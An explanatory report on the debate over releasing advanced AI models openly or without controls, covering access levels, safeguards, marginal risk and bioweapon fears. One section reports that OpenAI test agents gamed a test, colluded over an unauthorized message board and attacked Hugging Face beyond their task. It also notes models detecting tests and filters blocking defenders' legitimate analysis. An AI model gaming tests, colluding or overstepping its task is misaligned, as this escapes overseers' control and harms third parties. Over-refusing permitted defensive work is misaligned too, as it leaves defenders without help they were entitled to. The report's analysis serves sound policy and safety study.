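# Releasing Advanced AI Without Controls: The Case For and Against, and What Developers' Fear Shows

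## What it means to release an AI system without controls

Releasing an AI system without controls means giving the public a powerful model with no limit on who uses it, no duty to test it first, or both. Whether anyone should be free to do this is a policy question, but it has become mixed up with a question about evidence. Many of the people who build these models say the models frighten them, and outsiders disagree about whether that fear is a sign of real danger.

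The policy of release without controls and developers' fear belong together because outsiders cannot examine the strongest models. Mills (2026) reports in the news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, both hold models far more powerful than any they have released. According to the article's sources, many employees doubt that those models can be released safely. Outsiders can only study older models and look for harm already done, or decide how far to trust people who have seen more but may have money and reputations at stake. Even if the fear is well founded, part of the policy question remains open, because a rival may soon release a model as powerful as the one a company withholds.

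### Weights and the range of access

The models in dispute are large neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and can alter it by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning).

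Much of the argument about release is therefore about who gets the weights. Several arrangements fall between keeping a model entirely in-house and letting anyone download it.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | The developer | It can stop, retrain or delete the model |
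| Gated access | Users the developer has approved | The developer, which knows who each user is | It can drop a user or close the program |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | The developer, through logs and filters | It can tighten filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone with the hardware, or the money to rent it | Nobody, where people run private copies | Very little, because downloaded copies stay where they are |
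| Open weights with few or no safeguards | The same people, who have no safeguards to remove | Nobody, where people run private copies | Very little, for the same reason |

Even a model used only inside a company can do damage if it has internet access, and deleting the model afterwards does not repair the damage. Staff use new models for real tasks long before any customer sees them. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The model's weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have everything that an open release gives, probably without the developer's safeguards.

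Developers use gated access when they think a model is useful to some people but too risky to release to everyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a Tsinghua University study of how developers picture the people who might misuse their models, describes how company policies tie access to test results. A company may admit only verified users if a model crosses a lower danger threshold, and may keep the model from the public if it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview over cybersecurity concerns.

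Most people know AI through hosted access, in which a user types into a chat window, or a program sends requests, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without receiving the weights. Users can get around the safeguards on hosted models. One crowd-sourced project that Bengio and colleagues describe gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks, meaning inputs that got leading models to break their makers' rules. But the developer of a hosted model can see a new attack circulating and patch the model for every user at once, and it can often try again if the first patch fails.

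Publishing the weights ends that control. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take a model down, which stops many casual troublemakers but not a determined person who has kept a copy or found one elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. The same loss of control makes open weights useful to honest people, who can study the model, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anybody. Developers have built more than 170,000 further models on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news item on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

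The last two rows of the table differ less than their names suggest. An open-weight model can come with safeguards, usually a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can train that tendency away and delete any filtering code that came with the model. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but one skilled person can share the altered copy with the rest. The label "with safeguards" therefore describes only the model as first released. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training, although the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

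"Open weights" is also narrower than "open source", which traditionally means releasing enough material for others to study and rebuild the whole system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The weights matter most for safety because they are all a user needs to run the model.

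A developer can easily move a model along this range from hosted access to published weights, but no developer can move it back. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 17, 2026. Three days later it had to stop taking subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27 so that other organizations could host and modify the model.

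### Controls before, at and after release

Developers can apply some controls before anyone outside the company has the model. One is testing, which includes *red-teaming*, where people deliberately try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers use the results to decide explicitly whether to proceed or stop at each major stage of the work. They also recommend independent audits. Other early controls change the model itself. Developers can choose the training data so that the model never learns certain information, such as particular facts about viruses. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and by training it repeatedly on known attacks.

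Testing and refusal training don't guarantee safety. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and some find loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Refusal training mainly covers attacks its designers thought of.

At release, the developer decides who gets the model and on what terms. It can check users' identities, or start with a small group and watch for problems before giving more people access. If it releases the weights openly, the license is almost the only condition it can set, and a license doesn't stop people who are willing to break it.

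The remaining controls operate once people are using the model. Filters check its inputs and outputs, and monitoring systems look for suspicious accounts. If something goes wrong, the developer can ban a user, correct the model or shut it down. Barrett and colleagues want each developer to decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system. Almost all of these controls require people to use the model through the developer's servers, without direct access to the weights. A few weaker ones still work after open release, such as hidden marks that help investigators trace the source of a model or a piece of text, but people can often remove them.

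This is why testing matters much more when the weights are going to be public. The developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate what strangers will do to the weights. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for open-weight models to undergo further tests beyond those that suit a hosted model.

### Two meanings of "without controls"

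People who argue about uncontrolled release often mean different things by it. Some mean that anyone may have the model and use it however they like. Others mean that nobody has to test what the model can do before releasing it. A release can have either feature without the other.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, after serious testing. It fine-tuned its own model for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that the altered versions stayed below the level of danger it classes as "high". One can dispute the test or the threshold, but the example shows that a developer can test a model and still release it openly. A company can also offer a model it has barely examined through a chat window. It keeps the weights and can shut the model down, but neither the company nor its customers know what the model is capable of.

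Most large developers test their models under policies that they wrote themselves and can change, which falls short of a duty to test. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that this kind of risk management was still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law. Zhang found that, for the gravest kinds of misuse, governments had mainly required companies to disclose what they do and had seldom prescribed particular technical measures.

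A release can lack limits on access or lack required testing, and an argument about one may not apply to the other. Nobody can take back published weights, which is a reason for caution about access but has no bearing on whether a hosted model needs testing. The complaint that compulsory tests would burden small developers is about testing, and someone who makes it may be content for the largest companies to keep their weights private. Someone can also consistently support both open weights and compulsory testing.

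### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the leading American companies mostly offered hosted access and held back stronger models. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of model ability on September 1, and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight models were Chinese. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December. That comparison excludes the companies' unreleased models.

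The national pattern has exceptions, and developers in the United States can also choose between hosted and open release. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, explaining that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. Mozilla also records that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

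### Uplift, marginal risk and loss of control

*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, compared with the other tools that person has. It depends heavily on who the person is. A satellite navigation system greatly helps a visitor to a strange city but hardly helps a taxi driver who has worked there for thirty years. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to people with the model and to people with, for example, only a search engine, and comparing their results.

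*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. If ten shops in a town sell kitchen knives, an eleventh makes the town little more dangerous. Similarly, a model might give a novice considerable uplift over a search engine but pose little marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already free to download. A known weakness of the idea is that small additions accumulate. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk becomes large. It is also hard to agree on the baseline, and people who choose different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

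*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot readily be stopped. According to Bengio and colleagues, severe cases require a system that is capable of undermining human control, tends to use that capability, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Unlike misuse, it can happen without any user intending harm. It can also begin during internal use, which a rule about public release would not cover.

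Critics of uncontrolled release argue that some models could help a few people do enormous harm, and that a mistake in releasing weights can't be undone. Defenders of open release reply that wide access lets more people build with the models, inspect them and develop defenses, and prevents a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Others think the danger is overstated, because someone who knows how to do something terrible may still be far from able to do it. Some observers treat developers' fear as testimony from the people best placed to know, especially when those developers have something to lose by speaking up. Skeptics discount it because they suspect developers are promoting their products, seeking rules that hamper competitors, or repeating the shared assumptions of a small professional community.

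## The case that uncontrolled release is dangerous

The argument against releasing powerful AI without controls has five premises:

1. Some AI capabilities could let one person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. A model that anyone can use will reach some people who want to cause it.
3. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
4. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
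5. Models spread faster than societies build defenses against their misuse.

If all five premises hold, publishing a sufficiently capable model creates a danger that nobody can later remove. Premises 3 and 4 apply only to open weights, while the other three apply to any model the public can use, including one behind a chat window. The case against a hosted model is weaker because its developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. But if the developer hosts it without safeguards, attackers have none to remove, and a developer that never tested the model may not realize it needs withdrawing.

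Part of the evidence for premise 1 is that tests have failed to show that models are safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This result is weaker than evidence that the models do help, which has to come from trials with people and from recorded misuse.

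Publishing weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Attackers can study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share, and the developers of those closed models are unlikely to detect this research. Products built on an open model also inherit its flaws.

Premise 5 is stronger in some fields than in others. Security teams can use AI to find and fix software flaws, and one of Google's AI agents reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers in biology already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. They also found little evidence on whether most proposed defenses against AI misuse work. Everyone benefits from such defenses, so no single company or government has much reason to pay for them. Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for grants to protect societal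 systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that is spread over several causes.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a billion people can use a model, and that one in ten million of them would use it to attempt mass harm. That makes 100 attempts. If 1% of attempts succeed, the expected number of catastrophes is one:

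1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1

These numbers are invented. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so an expected value of one doesn't make a catastrophe certain.

As the example shows, a very rare motive and a very low success rate can still add up to a serious risk when enough people have access. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If only one user in a billion would attempt an attack, and only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 1 to 0.001. Nobody has good measurements of either fraction for attacks that could kill millions.

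The calculation gives the total risk, but the marginal risk may be much smaller. Suppose the same 100 people would have tried anyway, using other tools, with a success rate of 0.4%. The expected number of catastrophes without the model is then 0.4, so the release adds 0.6. If a freely downloadable model would already have given them a 1% success rate, the release adds nothing.

Different controls act on different parts of the calculation, and some of them stop working when the weights are public.

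| Control | What it reduces | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | The number of users, and the share of them who mean harm | No longer works |
| Account monitoring and bans | The number of attempts | No longer works on private copies |
| Refusal training and filters | The success rate | People can remove them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The success rate | Still helps, though further training can weaken it |
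| Withdrawing the model | The time in which people can make attempts | Doesn't reach existing copies |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The success rate of biological attacks | Still works |
| Early detection, vaccines and protective equipment | The deaths from each successful attack | Still work |

Testing isn't in the table because it doesn't reduce any of these quantities directly. It helps the developer decide which controls a model needs.

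If the 100 attempts in the example recur every year, a company that hosts the model can act on the first year's evidence, but after an open release only controls outside the model can reduce the toll.

### Why AI leaders worry most about an engineered pathogen

AI leaders who warn about misuse often name an engineered pathogen as their chief worry. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable personality, and therefore a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But Amodei notes that even skilled attackers of this kind lacked the ability to use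 contagious agents.

Amodei fears that a capable model would give an expert's ability to people with the motive to cause harm. He is less concerned about models supplying isolated facts than about the possibility that a model might patiently guide an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months, helping with problems as they came up, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

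Many kinds of attack require skill, so this reasoning alone wouldn't put biology first. Amodei puts it first because a pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage would probably happen before they were ready. He expects cyber risks to arrive sooner, but he considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people and thinks defenders might keep up with enough investment. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had demonstrated the danger to computer security, that biological risks might soon follow, and that risks from AI systems acting on their own might come not long after.

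The most extreme case Amodei considers is *mirror life*, meaning organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing organisms might be unable to break it down, and it could spread without limit. According to a 2024 scientific report, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that a model far more capable than any available in January 2026 could shorten that time. He calls the risk obscure but includes it because so much would be lost if it happened.

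Controls outside AI could stop some attackers. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests. But Amodei pointed out that US federal law did not require them to screen orders, and that 36 of 38 suppliers in an MIT study had fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. He supports mandatory screening in addition to safeguards on models. Anthropic runs a separate filter for weapons-related output, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users on some models. A competitor could save that money by not running such a filter.

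Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he has rarely seen it raised, is that people who could use a model for a biological attack might not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies of many violent people. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of careful work. In the invented example, this would make the share of users who attempt mass harm much smaller than one in ten million. Amodei replies that motives can change, that organized terrorists have shown plenty of patience, and that a single success would be enough. He would bet that no attack will happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk over "millions of people and a few years of time". This is why he doesn't want to depend on attackers' lack of interest, but his reply doesn't establish how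 many people would attempt an attack, and the size of the risk depends heavily on that number.

### How small risks accumulate

A developer can answer much of this by pointing out that its own model adds little to the existing risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions of risk compound.

A rule that compares each new model with the best one already available does not limit the total increase in an attacker's chance of success, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the rule allows any release that raises that chance by no more than 10% relative to the baseline. If ten releases in a row each raise it by the full 10%, all of them pass, but the attacker's chance is now 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. After twenty such releases, it is about 6.7 times as high.

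A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with those available in 2024. But then the tenth developer would fail the test largely because of what the other nine had done, and blocking its model would leave the earlier nine models in circulation. The marginal-risk test is a good guide to what one developer's decision changes. The cumulative argument is more useful for choosing a rule that covers all developers, since such a rule could stop the whole series of releases. It gives one company much less reason to hold back while its competitors continue. The case for a national rule is weakened in the same way if developers elsewhere keep publishing their models, as the makers of the leading Chinese models do.

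The total can also fall between releases. If DNA suppliers begin screening orders, an attacker may be less likely to succeed with this year's model than with last year's, even though the new model is better. The cumulative argument therefore relies on premise 5, and it is strongest where models improve faster than defenses.

The choice of comparison can also hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a new open-weight model has the same abilities as an existing hosted one. Its marginal risk might seem to be zero, but the hosted model has filters, monitoring and a developer who can shut it down. An attacker gains from having the same abilities without those restrictions. A fair comparison has to consider what attackers can get each model to do.

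### Loss of control

Loss of control could happen even if nobody wants to cause harm. It requires only a *misaligned* system, meaning one that pursues a goal its operators never meant it to have. The risk then depends on how many copies people run, for how long, and with what access to other computers. A tendency that appears in one run in a million might never show up in a developer's tests, but would appear often once millions of people were using the model.

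Uncontrolled release makes this worse. More people run the model, many of them less skilled than its developer at containing it, and if the weights are public, the developer can't step in. Bengio and colleagues note that people who build on an open model may also inherit an ability to get around monitoring. But outside researchers who have the weights can look for these faults and may find some that the developer missed.

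Until 2026, discussion of loss of control relied mostly on laboratory tests and thought experiments. Then a large group of AI agents attacked another company, though no person had told them to.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test its models' ability to attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps with little supervision. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up communication through an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators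 work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents' apparent motive was to do well on the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. When OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement, on July 21, it said the agents had been after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

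The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and made several errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

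The investigators did not assess the damage, so the accounts of it come from the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (passwords or digital keys), but found no tampering with the company's public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data. The agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the message board use was.

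The incident bears on public release only indirectly, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased. About 95% of the agents ran on this research model, which OpenAI says it never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was due to reach the public on July 9, in the middle of these events, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). But the copies involved were running inside OpenAI, with their filters against cyberattacks turned off for the test, and no outside user was involved. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack. A requirement to test models before release would not have prevented it either, because the attack happened during a test.

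The attack does provide evidence about what would happen if models like these were widely available. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. People who run downloaded weights can leave such filters out, and most of them couldn't watch their agents as closely as OpenAI can. Even OpenAI took days to notice the attack. Still, few private users could afford to run hundreds of agents for days at the level of effort this attack involved, so an accidental repeat by an ordinary user is less likely, at least until the cost falls.

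Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought stronger security controls alone would not prevent incidents like this attack as agents become more capable. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning people get.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei grants that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This projection assumes that agents become more capable while staying about as misaligned. If developers can train the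 tendencies away, as OpenAI says it is trying to do, the danger need not grow in proportion to the agents' abilities. Amodei also says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own, which makes it harder to blame the attack on one company's mistakes.

Hugging Face's defense complicates the case against open weights. The company used AI to help detect the intrusion, then tried to use leading hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and didn't have to send stolen credentials or details of the attack to another company.

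Hugging Face recommended that other defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Open weights helped in this case, but the model Hugging Face used was already public, so the episode is weak evidence for publishing a model as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face gated access to its models for security work. With that access before July, Hugging Face might not have needed an open model for the analysis, though it would still have had to share the attack data with OpenAI.

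## The case for open release

A person can accept that powerful AI is dangerous and still want developers to publish its weights. On this view, the danger is more tolerable when many people have the technology, because they can use it to protect themselves and nobody can take it away from them.

In July 2026, while Washington was debating a ban on open weights, more than 200 companies and other organizations signed Microsoft's open letter endorsing them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Many of the signatories would gain from the policy, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run their own models. Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI did, although both keep their strongest models closed.

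### What people can do with the weights

The security argument is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw in a system, while its defenders have to deal with all of them. The signatories argue that defenders therefore need models about as capable as the attackers', so that they can rehearse attacks and repair the flaws they find. A hosted model may not be enough, because its filters can block defenders as well as attackers, as they did at Hugging Face. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) described this problem two years earlier. The argument is weaker for defenders who can't act on what a model finds. A small hospital with old computers and no security staff gains little from a model that finds flaws the hospital can't repair, and its attackers can download the same model.

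Weights also let outsiders study a model in ways that a chat window doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research on safety, security and the inner workings of models require access to weights. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to remain available, but companies that host models regularly retire them. Safety filters can also interfere with research, so one team that wanted to simulate human behavior, including abusive speech, used models without them. But someone tracing where a model's biases came from needs the training data, which developers of open models rarely publish. Even when weights are available, outside scrutiny happens only if someone does the work.

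A bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send customers' records to the developer. The developer also can't cut the bank off by raising the price, changing the terms or retiring the model. For the bank, the permanence of an open release is an advantage, though it applies only to the version already downloaded.

Open weights can also lower prices, since they spare other companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, cost about $6 million (3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour). Several firms can host the same open model and compete on price, and customers can save expensive models for the problems that need them. But this competition is unlikely to reach chipmaking and large data centers, which a few companies dominate. Developers of open models also generally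 lack the records of user conversations that help closed developers improve their products, so they may find it hard to keep up.

### The concentration of power

The signatories also worry about leaving a critical technology with a few providers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, centers his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* on this concern. He objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, because the more powerful the technology, the more power those institutions would have over everyone else. He thinks it unwise to hope that an absolute power "will benevolently provide for humanity if sufficiently enlightened", and proposes basing safety on a balance of power. He argues that people should each be able to direct the technology themselves because they disagree about what makes a good life.

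If he is right, controls on release create their own danger. Officials who can decide which models the public may have could use that authority against critics, and companies that withhold their best models keep the advantage for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem that already exists, in which the developer of a closed model alone sets its limits for every user. People who have the weights can set different limits. They can also make their copies differ, which lowers the chance that one fault will affect every service built on the same model.

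A pause in advanced AI development is an alternative to both control by a few owners and release to everybody. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, responded to the essay by calling on governments to impose one, Fortune (2026) reported. If governments could enforce a pause, nobody would have the most powerful systems.

People with the same weights can also have very different amounts of power, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than a person with one computer. Under Zuckerberg's own plan, Meta would offer everyone a free service and auction extra computing power, so people with more money would still get more. A balance of power also works best between parties that fear retaliation, so it would do little to deter someone willing to die in the plague he started.

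Some people who agree with Zuckerberg don't trust him. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick accepts the case for open models but points out that Meta built a closed social network and sued a company that tried to build on it. He suspects that Zuckerberg started objecting to concentrated power because Meta was losing the AI race. That is a reason not to count on Meta to keep publishing its models, though it doesn't refute the argument for open release.

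### What Meta has done since 2024

Meta's policy has changed more than once. In July 2024, when it released the weights of Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. Selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so it lost little revenue by publishing them.

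A year later he was more guarded, saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, Meta turned back toward open weights. It published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the company launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish those weights.

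Meta released the larger open model on October 15. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a system with 816 billion parameters (individual weights) that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Many developers may use it for free, though the license limits commercial use. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public. It also tested the model for the risks that its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists as most severe: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta found that the model met its thresholds for release.

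Meta, one of the best-known advocates of open weights, tests its models first and decides case by case what to publish. But it sets the thresholds itself, and people with the weights can undo the extra training.

### The marginal-risk test

Any such threshold depends on what a release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues worked out the standard way of making the comparison. An earlier policy brief had recommended thinking about marginal risk, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records, and Kapoor and colleagues turned the recommendation into a procedure. The 25 of them included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub as well as university researchers. They borrowed from threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Their test has six steps:

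1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
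6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the fourth step, an analyst comparing an open model with a hosted one has to check how well the hosted model's safeguards work rather than assume it is safe.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, though their conclusions might still be right. The test doesn't always favor openness. In early 2024 the same researchers judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. But they judged that open models did add risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but open models made them easy for amateurs to produce,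 and good defenses were hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues say their test can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of. They set aside AI takeover as speculative, and their first step requires users to identify an attacker, so an accident like the attack on Hugging Face would be hard to fit in.

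Later researchers still use the comparison, but in different ways. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how long a restriction would delay each group of users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because people may later fine-tune the model or find ways around its safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation, and reserves the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that surpass the best closed ones. A later evaluation can warn defenders, but the developer can't withdraw a model that has already been openly released.

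### Applying the test to Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how well it could attack computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results for it and for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model.

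| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in exploiting 41 known browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to take full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a company network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Suppose a criminal of modest skill has a foothold in a small company's network and wants to take over the rest. Free hacking tools existed long before Kimi K3, though the simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The company may have ordinary defenses, such as software updates and barriers around its most important machines.

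Kimi K3 gets about six steps further than GLM-5.2, which the criminal could already download, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It looks weak next to the American models, but the institutes had switched off those models' filters, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. Criminals therefore gain a good deal from Kimi K3 unless they can get past the American models' filters, in which case they already have a better tool.

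The company could use Kimi K3 to look for its own weaknesses. But the institutes concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended" systems, whose owners seem least likely to use it this way. The simulated network also had no staff responding to the attack. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate well, since a model with a true rate of 2%, or of 30%, could plausibly have succeeded once. On this evidence, Kimi K3 added some risk for poorly defended networks and probably little for well-defended ones.

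That judgment soon needed revising. In September, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Kimi K3 added less to what people could do once they could also download Zhipu's model. Zhipu's release may have added much more, because before then most people could get that level of ability only from models with filters, if at all.

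### American companies and Chinese models

The House report, released on November 20, is mainly about how much American companies have come to rely on such models. Two Republican committee chairs wrote it, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. Their seven-month investigation included document requests to, and briefings from, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

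IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would miss most of this use. The lawmakers found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

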